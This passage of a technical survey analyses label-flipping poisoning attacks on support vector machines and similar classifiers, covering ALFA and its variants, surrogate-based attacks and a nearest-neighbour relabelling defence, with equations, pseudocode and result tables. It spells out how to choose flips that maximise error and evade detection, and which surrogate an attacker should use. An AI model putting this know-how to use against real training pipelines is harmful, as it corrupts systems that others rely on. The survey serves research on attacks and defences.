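The relaxation is exact when all flips cost the same. For any fixed classifier, the objective is linear in the $q_i$, so some optimal solution has every $q_i$ equal to 0 or 1. Solving the linear programme then amounts to ranking the points by how much each flip lowers the objective and taking the top $L$. Rounding matters only if there are ties or unequal costs.

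After the first retraining, neither step of the alternation can raise the objective, so the procedure has to settle. In the 2012 experiments it usually did so within 5 to 10 rounds, which took about three seconds with 300 training points. But it may settle on a pair of flips and classifier that neither step can improve, even though a different pair would give a lower objective. How often this happens is unknown, because Xiao, Xiao and Eckert abandoned an exhaustive search over $7 \times 10^{30}$ combinations that would have found the true optimum.

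ALFA can also take much longer than three seconds. In *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) timed it on ten data sets. On the slowest, which had 1,178 training points, it took 406 seconds on average. They propose Falfa, a faster relative that applies the same objective to neural networks and took 22 seconds on the same data set. They attribute part of the difference to ALFA's doubled labels. That part is avoidable, because one indicator per point is enough and, with equal costs, a sort can replace the linear programme.

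### A worked example

For each point, let the score $m_i = y_i f_y(x_i)$ be the product that determines its hinge loss under the original SVM. Flipping the label raises the point's loss under the original SVM by

$$h(m_i) = \max(0,\, 1 + m_i) - \max(0,\, 1 - m_i).$$

If $m_i'$ is the same score under the retrained SVM, flipping raises the loss there by $h(m_i')$. The gain from a flip, meaning the amount by which it lowers the sum in the objective, is therefore

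$$G_i = h(m_i) - h(m_i').$$

In the first round, no SVM has been retrained yet, so the new losses are set to zero and the gain is just $h(m_i)$. For example, four points from a larger training set might have scores of 2.5, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.4. For the point at 2.5, the loss is 0 with the true label and 3.5 with the false one, so the gain is 3.5. For the point at 0.3, the loss rises from 0.7 to 1.3, a gain of 0.6. The point at −0.4 is already misclassified. Its loss is 1.4 with the true label and 0.6 with the false one, so the gain is −0.8 and flipping it would hurt the attacker.

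If the budget allows two flips among these four, the first linear programme picks the points at 2.5 and 1.2. The attacker now retrains. The scores after retraining in this table are invented, but they illustrate what can happen:

| Point | Score, original SVM | Gain, first round | Score, retrained SVM | Gain, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far beyond the margin | 2.5 | **3.5** | 1.8 | 0.7 |
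| Just beyond the margin | 1.2 | **2.2** | −1.1 | **4.3** |
| Inside the margin | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.9 | **2.4** |
| Misclassified | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 | 1.4 |

The boundary has moved past the point that started at 1.2 and the one at 0.3, whose label the attacker had not flipped, but it is still far from the point at 2.5. In the second round, ALFA therefore stops flipping the furthest point and flips the two in the middle. A flip wastes budget if the retrained SVM still assigns the point its original label, and the attacker can identify such flips only by retraining.

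The shape of $h$ also disfavors the furthest points in later rounds. $h$ rises twice as steeply inside the margin as outside it, so moving the boundary across a nearby point changes $h$ more than moving it somewhat closer to a distant one.

The attack depends on starting the new losses at zero. If they started at the losses of the original SVM, $m_i'$ would equal $m_i$ for every point and all the gains would be zero. No flip would then improve the linear programme's objective, and the search could end at its starting point.

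### Three simpler ways to choose

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with three simpler strategies. Uniform random flipping represents label noise without an adversary. Nearest-first flips the points closest to the boundary and represents a careless annotator who gets the hard cases wrong. Furthest-first flips the points furthest from the boundary and represents a malicious annotator who mislabels the easy ones. ALFA's first round is almost the same as furthest-first, except that it avoids points that lie far from the boundary on the wrong side. Their comparison did not include the 2011 attack.

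The first tests used artificial two-dimensional data in two patterns, one with classes separated by a straight line and the other by a parabola. Each SVM was trained on 100 points, 20 of them with flipped labels, and tested on 800 points.

| Pattern and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
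| Line, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabola, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabola, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

ALFA did the most damage in all four cases. The gap was widest for the RBF kernel on the parabola, where ALFA caused more than three times as many errors as furthest-first. The error rate there was about twice the share of flipped labels, so the retrained classifier must have misclassified many inputs whose labels were not flipped. For the linear SVM on the straight-line pattern, flipping 20 per cent of the labels produced an error rate of only 21.8 per cent. In the third row, a straight line was a poor fit for the pattern even before the attack, and ALFA tilted it by almost 90 degrees.

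These figures don't fully support the paper's comments on the weaker strategies. The paper calls nearest-first the least effective, but random flips did less damage in three of the four rows. It also describes the SVM as quite stable under random flips, although they nearly doubled the RBF kernel's error on the parabola.

### How many flips make an SVM useless

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert ran their main experiment on ten standard data sets, with training sets of 100, 200 and 300 points, and repeated each test 60 times. The test sets contained equal numbers from both classes, so guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent. They measured what share of the labels each strategy had to flip to raise the SVM's error to that level. The table below gives the results for 200 training points, ordered by how few flips ALFA needed with the RBF kernel. The last column gives the lowest error rate on the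 vertical axis of the paper's plots for the RBF kernel. The curves begin at zero flips, so the SVM's error on clean data must be at least this high.

| Data set | Linear, furthest-first | Linear, ALFA | RBF, random | RBF, furthest-first | RBF, ALFA | RBF error axis starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 24.6% | 22.6% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 35% |
| connect-4 | 24.4% | 27.5% | 18.5% | 8.7% | 5.3% | 35% |
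| acoustic | 18.8% | 17.3% | 16.3% | 10.2% | 7.1% | 20% |
| seismic | 28.3% | 28.7% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 20% |
| ijcnn1 | 21.5% | 20.8% | 19.4% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 35% |
| letter | 17.1% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 30% |
| a9a | 27.1% | 29.8% | 31.5% | 18.8% | 12.0% | 20% |
| dna | 45.8% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 31.6% | 17.0% | 0% |
| gisette | 37.9% | 37.9% | 38.7% | 28.4% | 17.8% | 10% |
| satimage | 29.8% | 25.5% | 41.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% | 0% |

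The paper states that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels. With the RBF kernel, this is true in all 30 comparisons, which cover every data set and training set size. With 200 training points, ALFA had to flip 11 per cent of the labels on average, compared with 17 per cent for furthest-first and 27 per cent for random flips.

This is not true with the linear kernel, where ALFA needed the fewest flips in 14 of the 30 comparisons, furthest-first in 12 and random flips in 2, with 2 ties. At 200 points, ALFA and furthest-first both needed to flip about 27 per cent of the labels on average. Furthest-first did better at all three sizes on a9a, connect-4 and letter. Random flips won only on dna, where even ALFA had to flip over 40 per cent of the labels.

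ALFA starts from nearly the same flips as furthest-first and then tries to improve them over several rounds. Where it lost to furthest-first, as on a9a or letter, the later rounds must have lowered the objective while making the attack weaker. That can happen because the objective measures how well the retrained SVM fits the tainted labels, not how many test inputs it gets wrong. A straight boundary also has little freedom to fit around a group of points, so there is less to gain from choosing the group carefully. Xiao and colleagues also found in 2015 that furthest-first does rather well against linear SVMs but not against those with an RBF kernel.

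### Which data sets were easy to attack

Much of the apparent vulnerability in the table's RBF results comes from classifiers that already performed poorly before the attack. ALFA needed to flip less than 10 per cent of the labels on half of the data sets, and on covtype it needed only 2.2 per cent of 200 labels, which is four or five. But on covtype, connect-4 and ijcnn1, the SVM misclassified at least 35 per cent of the test inputs with no labels flipped, so the attack had at most 15 percentage points left to add. The three data sets that needed the most flips, dna, gisette and satimage, are also the ones where the error axis starts lowest.

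Poor settings are a likely reason, since the 2012 experiments fixed $C$ at 1 for every data set. When Xiao and colleagues chose the settings by cross-validation in 2015, they got a $C$ of 64 for ijcnn1 with the RBF kernel, and 8 for acoustic and seismic.

A 50 per cent error rate can also be easier to reach than it sounds, because an SVM that puts every input into the same class gets exactly half of a balanced test set wrong. If the RBF kernel is so narrow that most test inputs resemble no training point, the weighted votes nearly vanish and the offset $b$ decides the class. Starting from 100 labels in each class, a few flips in one direction would then tip $b$ towards the majority. This may have happened on covtype, where flipping only 6.6 per cent of the labels at random was enough, though the paper does not report which classes the errors fell in.

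With both kernels, ALFA had to flip more labels when the training set was larger, but the share it had to flip rose only with the RBF kernel. On average, that share rose from 8 per cent at 100 training points to almost 13 per cent at 300. With the linear kernel, it fell slightly, from about 30 to 26 per cent.

At large budgets, furthest-first pushed the error of the RBF SVM above 50 per cent on a9a, connect-4 and letter, while ALFA held it near 50. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert count this in ALFA's favour. They reason that a classifier that is wrong 60 per cent of the time still carries information, because its owner could reverse every answer. This is a fair point, but an owner who knew the error rate would look for the cause rather than simply reverse the answers, and an owner who didn't know it would be worse off at 60 per cent than at 50.

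### Later tests

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert gave no figures for the damage that ALFA did to the kernel-corrected SVM of 2011. Bal and colleagues supplied some in 2025, using the two interlocking crescents and $C = 10$:

| Labels flipped by ALFA | Error, ordinary SVM | Error, corrected SVM |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| 25% | 25.0% | 27.1% |

The correction made little difference at any budget. With a quarter of the labels flipped, all eight methods in the test, including Bal and colleagues' own defence, had an error of at least 23.7 per cent.

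Chang and colleagues ran ALFA on ten tabular data sets with 455 to 1,600 training points, against RBF SVMs tuned by cross-validation. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 10.9 percentage points, and by about 7 on average. The same share of flips had reduced accuracy to the level of guessing on half of the 2012 data sets. Chang and colleagues' larger training sets and better settings probably explain much of why their drops were smaller. Random flips at the same rate lowered the accuracy of neural networks by about 1 point on average.

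In both of these later tests, ALFA adds at most slightly more error than the share of labels it flips. This is roughly what its objective suggests, since a classifier can satisfy it by getting the flipped points wrong and the rest right. The much larger errors on the 2012 parabola and the small real data sets depend on the boundary misclassifying many unflipped inputs as well. With more training points, each group of flips has more correct labels around it to prevent that.

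ALFA can also be hard for the victim to notice, a danger that error rates on clean test data do not capture. Random label flips lowered accuracy on the training data about as fast as on the test data, which could warn the victim that something was wrong. Under ALFA, training accuracy held up much better. On hard data sets it even rose as the attacker flipped more labels, making a difficult problem look easy. This happens because ALFA selects labels that the retrained SVM can fit. A victim who has no trusted test set, and judges the classifier by how well it fits the training labels, would see little cause for concern.

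ALFA does much worse when the attacker can only add examples and the victim discards training examples that look like outliers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested a variant that takes examples from the test set, flips their labels and adds them to the training set. It was fast but did significantly less damage than their own three attacks, which also design the inputs. With 3 per cent poisoned data, those three raised the error on Enron, a collection of real and spam email, to between 18 and 24 per cent. Koh and colleagues conclude that, against such a filter, an attacker seems to need control of the inputs to do a lot of damage with a few examples.

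## Four search methods compared on the same support vector machines, 2015

The 2012 tests of ALFA did not include the 2011 attack. In 2015 the Munich and Cagliari groups behind the two attacks published a joint paper in *Neurocomputing*. In it, Xiao and colleagues revised both attacks, added two new ones, and ran all four against the same SVMs, with random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips for comparison.

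All four aim for tainted labels $z$ that make $J(f_z, y)$ large, meaning that the SVM trained on them fits the true labels badly. Each takes a different route:

| Attack | What the attacker varies | What the attacker looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ALFA | flips and classifier in turn | tainted labels that the retrained SVM fits well and the original SVM fits badly |
| ALFA-CR | labels treated as real numbers | a high $J(f_z, y)$ |
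| ALFA-tilt | sets of flips built from random SVMs | a large rotation of the boundary |
| Correlated clusters | groups of flips, changed one label at a time | many training points misclassified after retraining |

ALFA is the 2012 method with minor corrections. The other three need more explanation.

### ALFA-CR: following a gradient

ALFA-CR (continuous relaxation) lets each label take any value in a fixed range, such as −1 to +1. A point labelled 0.5 has to reach $f(x) = 2$, not 1, before its hinge loss vanishes, and at the same weight $\alpha$ it contributes half as much to the classifier's decision as a point labelled 1. A point labelled 0 contributes nothing, and one with a negative label counts towards the other class. Because the labels vary continuously, the attacker can compute the gradient of $J(f_z, y)$ with respect to them and move them all in the direction that raises it fastest.

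The difficulty is that changing a label also changes the trained SVM. For one label $z_\ell$, the effect on the decision function at $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_z(x_i)}{\partial z_\ell} = \alpha_\ell\, k(x_\ell, x_i) + \sum_{j} z_j\, k(x_j, x_i)\, \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial z_\ell} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial z_\ell}.$$

The first term is the change in the point's own contribution to the classifier's output, which the attacker can calculate directly. The other two describe how retraining would shift all the points' weights and the offset.

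To predict that shift without retraining, Xiao and colleagues sort the training points into reserve points ($\alpha = 0$), margin points (on the edge of the margin) and error points ($\alpha = C$). For a small enough change in a label, no point moves from one group to another. Reserve points then keep a weight of 0 and error points keep $C$, so only the weights of the margin points and the offset can move. The margin points must also stay on the edge, where $z_i f_z(x_i) = 1$, and the sum of all $\alpha_i z_i$ must stay at zero. Write $S$ for the set of margin points and a prime for the derivative with respect to $z_\ell$. These conditions become

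$$
\begin{aligned}
z_i \Bigl( \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, k(x_j, x_i)\, \alpha_j' + b' \Bigr) &= -\,z_i\, \alpha_\ell\, k(x_\ell, x_i) - \mathbb{1}[i = \ell]\, f_z(x_i) \quad \text{for each } i \in S, \\
\sum_{j \in S} z_j\, \alpha_j' &= -\,\alpha_\ell.
\end{aligned}
$$

With 30 margin points, there are 31 linear equations in 31 unknowns, which a computer solves immediately. The technique comes from work on updating an SVM as new data arrive. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had already used it in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) to calculate where an attacker should move an injected input.

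The full attack runs as follows:

1. Set $z = y$ and train the SVM.
2. Compute the gradient, move every label a small step along it, and pull back any label that leaves the allowed range.
3. Retrain the SVM. If $J(f_z, y)$ is the highest so far, store these soft labels as the best.
4. At regular intervals, rank the points by how far their best soft labels have moved from the true ones. Discard the soft labels in use and continue from the true labels with the top $p$ flipped outright, where $p$ goes up by one each time.
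5. Stop when $p$ reaches $L$.

With 200 steps and a budget of 20, the attacker would add a hard flip every ten steps. It redoes the ranking each time, so a label flipped early can revert later.

The equations imply a limitation that the paper does not discuss. If $x_\ell$ is a reserve point, then $\alpha_\ell = 0$, so every right-hand side is zero and so is the gradient. Slightly weakening the label of a point far beyond the margin therefore has no effect, even though flipping it completely might do great damage. ALFA-CR must begin with points on or inside the margin, and can select the others only once the boundary has moved. The 2011 attack and the first round of ALFA instead start with the most confidently classified points.

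For margin points, the gradient can even indicate the wrong direction for the effect of a full flip. Suppose an SVM on a line has two training points, at −1 and +1, with labels equal to their positions and the boundary at 0. If the attacker lowers the right-hand label to 0.9, the SVM has to raise $f$ there to about 1.11 to keep the point on the edge of the margin. The boundary shifts to about −0.05, away from that point. A full flip has the opposite effect, because both points are then labelled −1 and the SVM assigns everything to that class.

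Rounding is also riskier in ALFA-CR than in ALFA. When all flips count equally against the budget, ALFA's relaxed problem has a solution, for any fixed classifier, that flips each label fully or not at all. ALFA-CR places no budget on the soft labels, so the best ones may spread small changes over most of the training set, and the $p$ largest changes are not guaranteed to make a good set of flips.

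### ALFA-tilt: selecting for rotation

ALFA-tilt builds its candidate sets the same way as the 2011 attack, but keeps the set that rotates the boundary most instead of the one with the highest error.

Nelson, Biggio and Laskov had earlier justified using rotation by assuming that inputs are spread evenly through the space. If they fill a disc and the boundary runs through its centre, rotating the boundary by 30 degrees changes the prediction for a sixth of them, and rotating it by 90 degrees changes it for half. Real inputs are not spread evenly, so the angle is only a rough guide to the error. The angle also does not depend on the offset $b$, so a boundary that slides sideways without turning has an angle of zero, however many inputs end up on the wrong side.

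If $w$ and $w'$ describe the SVM before and after the attack, and $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are the corresponding weights, the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\langle w', w \rangle}{\lVert w' \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i' \alpha_j\, z_i y_j\, k(x_i, x_j)}{\lVert w' \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

The attacker computes the two lengths from the kernel in the same way, and so never has to write out $w$, which has infinitely many components for an RBF kernel.

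Equation (27) and the pseudocode in the paper mistakenly maximise the cosine. The cosine is 1 when the boundary has not turned at all, so maximising it would select the candidate that rotates the boundary least. The stated aim is to rotate the boundary as much as possible, which requires the lowest cosine. Demontis and colleagues, who include Biggio, describe the method in 2017 as maximising the angle. The original experiments presumably did so too, since ALFA-tilt had the highest error of any attack in one of them.

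### Correlated clusters: testing groups by retraining

Both ALFA-CR and ALFA-tilt use a proxy for the error. Correlated clusters instead retrains the SVM after each proposed change and counts the training points that the retrained SVM misclassifies, judged by their true labels. "Correlated" is used loosely here to mean that some flips do more damage in combination.

The attacker begins with a small population of clusters, each a single random flip. For every cluster, the attacker tries a random selection of one-label changes, about $L$ of them, and records the error after each. The search then repeats these steps:

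1. Take the cluster and change with the highest recorded error, and form a new cluster from them.
2. If the new cluster exceeds the budget, undo whichever flip costs the attacker least.
3. Retrain, and store the cluster if its error is the highest so far.
4. Try about $L$ random one-label changes to the new cluster.
5. Drop the worst cluster from the population.

A change can also restore a true label, so the search can undo an early mistake. Keeping several clusters makes the attacker less likely to get stuck with a poor first choice. Still, the search is greedy and samples only a fraction of the possible changes, so it may never find two flips that are damaging together but harmless separately.

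### Twenty flips on artificial data

The first experiment used two-dimensional data in two patterns, one that a straight line separates perfectly and one that takes a parabola. Xiao and colleagues trained each SVM on 200 points with $C = 1$, flipped 20 of the labels, and tested on another 800 points. To be fair to random flipping, they kept the best of ten random sets. Xiao and colleagues report these test errors, in per cent:

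| Pattern and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA | ALFA-tilt | ALFA-CR | Correlated clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, linear SVM | 2.25 | 5.5 | 4.125 | 4.875 | 4.875 | 5.125 | 8 | **10** |
| Line, RBF | 2.25 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 2.375 | 10.375 | **16.375** | 14.5 | 11.875 |
| Parabola, linear SVM | 25.5 | 25.75 | 25 | 26.75 | **27.5** | 25 | 26.875 | **27.5** |
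| Parabola, RBF | 2.5 | 5.875 | 6 | 2.875 | 14.625 | 8.625 | 13.125 | **21.75** |

Correlated clusters did the most damage on the parabola with the RBF kernel, where flipping a tenth of the labels raised the error from 2.5 to 21.75 per cent. It also did the most damage on the line with a linear SVM, and it tied with ALFA in the third row of the table. In the second row it came third, behind ALFA-tilt and ALFA-CR, although it is the only one of the four methods that counts actual errors.

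According to the paper, its four attacks generally produce higher error rates than the simple ones. All four do with the RBF kernel, but the results with the linear kernel are less clear. On the linear data, ALFA only equalled furthest-first, and both ALFA and ALFA-tilt did less damage than the best of ten random sets. In the third row, a straight boundary misclassified a quarter of the inputs before any labels were flipped, and no attack changed that rate by more than 2 percentage points. ALFA-tilt and nearest-first lowered it slightly. Each row comes from one sample of 200 points, so small differences between attacks mean little.

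### Why a bounded kernel did not help

Earlier theory had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF as protection against altered training data. Andreas Christmann and Ingo Steinwart had shown in 2004 that these kernels limit the influence of small changes in the training data on SVM-like methods. A linear kernel's similarity grows without limit as a point moves outwards, so an attacker who controls the inputs can place one point far enough out to pull the whole boundary towards it. An RBF similarity never exceeds 1, and no training point's weight exceeds $C$, so a single point can add at most $C$ to the decision function anywhere.

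The bound protects against points moved to extreme positions, but an attacker who can only flip labels cannot move points. The RBF kernel also lets the boundary bend, so a compact group of false labels can pull one section of it out of place while the correct labels elsewhere stay well fitted. A straight boundary has to compromise between the group and all the other points. The first two rows of the table are comparable because both SVMs had an error of 2.25 per cent before the attack. All four attacks did more damage with the RBF kernel, and the strongest raised the error to over 16 per cent, against 10 per cent with the linear kernel.

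Xiao and colleagues say that this somewhat contradicts the theory. The conflict is weaker than they imply, because 20 well-chosen points can have a large combined effect even when the effect of each one is limited. They also suggest that a non-linear kernel may make an SVM less secure, but the evidence for this is thinner, since their attacks behaved similarly with both kernels on real data.

### Why distant points matter less to an RBF kernel

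Furthest-first hardly affected the RBF SVMs. It raised the error on the linear pattern from 2.25 to 2.375 per cent, or one more mistake in 800, and added three mistakes on the parabolic pattern. It was fairly effective against linear SVMs on real data.

Much of this difference comes from the kernels. With a linear kernel, a mislabelled point shifts $w$ in proportion to its distance from the origin, and any change in $w$ affects predictions everywhere. With an RBF kernel, a point influences only inputs similar to it. The points with the highest $y_i f(x_i)$ also tend to lie deep inside their class, where many correctly labelled neighbours outweigh a false label. Xiao and colleagues conclude that label flips far from the boundary may not generally affect non-linear SVMs. Bal and colleagues similarly argue that such flips are easy to spot and that soft-margin SVMs resist outliers, so the simulated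 attacker in their 2025 defence flips points with large weights instead.

This does not hold as a general rule. In 2012, with the same line pattern and an RBF kernel, furthest-first raised the error from 3.2 to 26.5 per cent, but it flipped 20 labels out of 100 rather than 20 out of 200. Once enough points deep inside a class carry false labels, they may outweigh their neighbours instead, which would explain the abrupt change. Weerasinghe and colleagues, whose SVMs also appear to have used an RBF kernel, likewise did more damage with the furthest points than with the nearest.

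### Five real data sets

For the main experiment, Xiao and colleagues took 500 training points and 500 test points from each of five standard data sets: dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice. They flipped up to 20 per cent of the labels and averaged the results over five folds. Unlike in 2012, they tuned the SVMs. They used five-fold cross-validation to choose $C$ from values between 1/128 and 1,024, and the width of the RBF kernel from a similar range. They kept each SVM's settings fixed as they flipped more labels, whereas a real victim would have to tune on the tainted labels.

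With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the four attacks brought the error close to 50 per cent, while the three simple strategies hardly reached 30. These figures summarise all the data sets, and the paper gives individual results only as curves. The error from the four attacks exceeds the 40 per cent lower bound from learning theory for a deterministic classifier at this flip rate.

The 2015 SVMs withstood more flipped labels than those of 2012, when ALFA made an RBF SVM useless by flipping less than 10 per cent of the labels on acoustic, ijcnn1 and seismic. More data and better settings probably both helped.

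Correlated clusters was the most effective attack overall, reaching almost 50 per cent error on dna and seismic with the RBF kernel. ALFA and ALFA-tilt did about as well on acoustic and ijcnn1. But the comparison with 20 per cent of labels flipped does not separate the four attacks well, because an error near 50 per cent leaves little room for a better attack to raise it further.

### The price of retraining

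Xiao and colleagues say that correlated clusters takes significantly more computing time, but they publish no timings. The pseudocode gives an idea of the difference. For 100 flips among 500 points, the attacker has to train roughly this many SVMs:

| Attack | SVMs trained | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| ALFA | 5 to 10, if it settles as fast as in 2012 | rounds until the flips stop changing |
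| ALFA-tilt | one per random SVM, plus one | how many candidates the attacker wants |
| ALFA-CR | at least 100 | at least one gradient step per flip |
| Correlated clusters | more than 10,000 | about 100 trial changes in each of at least 100 rounds |

ALFA-CR could take less computation than its number of training runs implies. The labels change only slightly at each step, so the previous weights are a good starting point for the next run. Xiao and colleagues suggest this shortcut and leave a faster, purpose-built update to later work. They offer no such shortcut for correlated clusters, though the attacker could run its trials in parallel.

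Training a small SVM 10,000 times is no great obstacle for an attacker with one valuable target, but it is for researchers who have to repeat an attack across many data sets, budgets and defences. Weerasinghe and colleagues and Bal and colleagues tested their defences against ALFA and ALFA-tilt, while Demontis and colleagues used only ALFA-tilt and random flips. None of them included correlated clusters, the strongest attack of 2015, so their results may overstate how well the defences would hold up against it.

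### Limits and other uses

Xiao and colleagues name two assumptions as the main limits of their work, that every label flip has the same cost and that the attacker has perfect knowledge. They expect the first to be easy to relax, but ALFA-CR, ALFA-tilt and correlated clusters would then need a new rule for choosing between one high-cost flip and several low-cost ones.

Weerasinghe and colleagues accept that assuming perfect knowledge overestimates real attackers, but defend the assumption, arguing that a system's safety should not depend on secrecy. Xiao and colleagues left open whether the damage stays as large when the attacker knows less.

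The paper also proposes other uses for these search methods. If a developer minimises the objective instead of maximising it, the methods could suggest labels for unlabelled data. They could also identify the examples whose labels affect the classifier most, which are the ones most worth paying an expert to check.

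## Attackers who do not know the victim model, and defenders who correct labels

The attacks of 2011 to 2015 assume that the attacker knows the victim's algorithm and settings. A crowd worker or a spammer rarely knows either. Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, computed flips on a surrogate model and then trained other models on the altered labels. Flips computed on linear surrogates damaged most of the victims, while those computed on an RBF SVM often did much less harm to other kinds of model.

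In these tests, the attacker doesn't know the model but still has the whole training set with its true labels. Demontis and colleagues describe a weaker attacker, who has to gather similar data and train a surrogate on it, but they assume perfect knowledge in their experiments.

### Computing the flips on a surrogate

The attacker first decides what the victim's classifier should look like. For an indiscriminate attack, Zhao and colleagues train a classifier on the data with every label reversed, which gives a weight vector $w^*$ that is wrong about nearly everything. For a targeted attack, they train it on the chosen inputs with the labels the attacker wants. The attacker then looks for at most $L$ flips that turn the surrogate's boundary towards $w^*$:

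$$\max_{z} \; \frac{w_z^\top w^*}{\lVert w_z \rVert\, \lVert w^* \rVert},$$

where $w_z$ comes from training the surrogate on the tainted labels $z$. ALFA-tilt also rotates the boundary, but has no particular direction as its goal.

As in ALFA, each point gets an indicator $q_i$ between 0 (keep the label) and 1 (flip it). The search, called projected gradient ascent, runs as follows:

1. Draw random values for the $q_i$, flip the labels with the highest ones, and train the surrogate.
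2. Compute how the cosine changes with each $q_i$, and move all of them a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Pull the $q_i$ back so that each lies between 0 and 1 and their total is at most $L$.
4. Starting from the true labels, flip those with the highest $q_i$ and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solution settles or the attacker runs out of rounds.

Zhao and colleagues ran this 50 times and kept the best result. Step 4 of their pseudocode, taken literally, would flip every label, the same mistake as in the 2012 version of ALFA. Their program presumably flips only the top $L$.

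Step 2 estimates how changing a label affects the linear surrogate's weight vector, $w_z = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i x_i$, by treating the $\alpha_i$ as fixed, so that changing $z_i$ changes $w_z$ by $\alpha_i x_i$ per unit. ALFA-CR solves a system of equations to find how retraining would shift the $\alpha_i$, but this attack accounts for the shift only by retraining. Each round therefore takes little more computation than training one linear classifier, and the attack handles large data sets much better than ALFA does.

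The shortcut shares a weakness with ALFA-CR. Points safely beyond the margin have zero weight, so nothing in the search favors flipping them. The random starts probably help, because a point whose label starts out flipped will usually gain weight.

On W8a, a standard data set of 10,000 points, flipping 30 per cent of the labels lowered a linear SVM's accuracy from 90 to 30 per cent. The attack did more damage than ALFA and than the best of 50 random sets of flips. However, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on the training points, including those with flipped labels. A classifier that simply learnt the false labels would already lose 30 percentage points on this measure, and might do better on new inputs.

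### Which surrogates transfer

For the transfer tests, Zhao and colleagues used five surrogates. Three are linear: an SVM, logistic regression (which replaces the hinge loss with a smooth one) and a least-squares SVM (which uses a squared loss). The other two are SVMs with a polynomial and an RBF kernel. The victims were these five models plus a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method. The attacker flipped 30 per cent of the labels. The table gives the error of five victims for two of the surrogates:

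| Data set | Surrogate | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | linear SVM | 60% | 45% | 37% | 51% | 61% |
| Australian | RBF SVM | 18% | 22% | 33% | 45% | 52% |
| Spambase | linear SVM | 55% | 53% | 38% | 45% | 65% |
| Spambase | RBF SVM | 17% | 19% | 16% | 46% | 22% |
| Skin | linear SVM | 44% | 41% | 41% | 42% | 44% |
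| Skin | RBF SVM | 6% | 10% | 9% | 62% | 42% |

On the Skin dataset, label flips computed on an RBF SVM raised that model's error to 62 per cent but left a linear SVM's error at 6 per cent. Flips computed on the linear SVM produced an error of at least 37 per cent for every victim model in the table.

The paper does not explain the difference, but a possible reason is geometric. To rotate a straight boundary, the attacker needs false labels across a large region that all push it in the same direction, and a flexible model will fit those labels too. Against an RBF SVM, the attacker can flip compact groups of labels that each bend one part of the boundary, but a linear model averages out these local effects. An attacker who has to guess the victim's model should therefore pick a linear surrogate, which also takes the least compute to train.

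The results for the other two victims are weaker evidence about transfer. The nearest-neighbour classifier had an error of 25 to 31 per cent in all 15 tests, and exactly 30 per cent in ten of them. A classifier would have that error if it memorised the tainted labels and was then tested on the same points. Zhao and colleagues ran MATLAB's nearest-neighbour classifier with its default settings, which use a single neighbour, and the nearest neighbour of a training point is the point itself. The decision tree's errors of 24 to 38 per cent may have a similar cause.

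### A greedy attack that needs only retraining

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) returns to a fully informed attacker, who also has a validation set of correctly labelled data not used in training. The attacker tries flipping each label in turn, retraining the classifier each time and measuring its loss on the validation set. The attacker keeps the flip that raises the loss most, then repeats the search over the remaining labels until the budget runs out.

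This resembles correlated clusters, the strongest attack of 2015, but it tests every possible next flip instead of a random selection, and it never reverses a flip. It can therefore miss two flips that do damage only together. It is also slow. With 100 training points and 20 flips, the attacker trains 1,810 classifiers. With 10,000 points and 2,000 flips, they would have to train about 18 million.

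Paudice and colleagues therefore trained on only 100 points at a time, validated on another 100, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The victim was a linear classifier with the hinge loss.

| Data set | Examples | Features | Error with 20% of labels flipped, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreastCancer | 569 | 30 | 2.8 times |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 6.0 times |
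| Spambase | 4,100 | 54 | 4.5 times |

### Letting the neighbours vote

The defence in the same paper rests on the idea that a damaging flip usually lies deep inside the wrong class, surrounded by points with the opposite label. Before training, the defender does the following for every training point:

1. Find its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other training points.
2. Work out which label is most common among them, and what share of them carry it.
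3. If that share is at least a threshold $\eta$, give the point the neighbours' label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

The threshold lies between 0.5 and 1, and the main experiments set it to 0.5. With two classes, the more common label has at least half the votes, so at this setting every point takes its neighbours' majority label, and its own recorded label is used only in votes on other points. A higher threshold changes fewer correct labels but also misses more false ones. Paudice and colleagues found that higher thresholds gave less protection under attack but slightly better results on clean data. They chose $k$ with the validation set, so the defender needs a validation set it can trust.

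With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, relabelling brought the error back to about its level with clean labels on BreastCancer and Spambase, and close to that level on MNIST. Relabelling made the classifier slightly worse when there was no attack.

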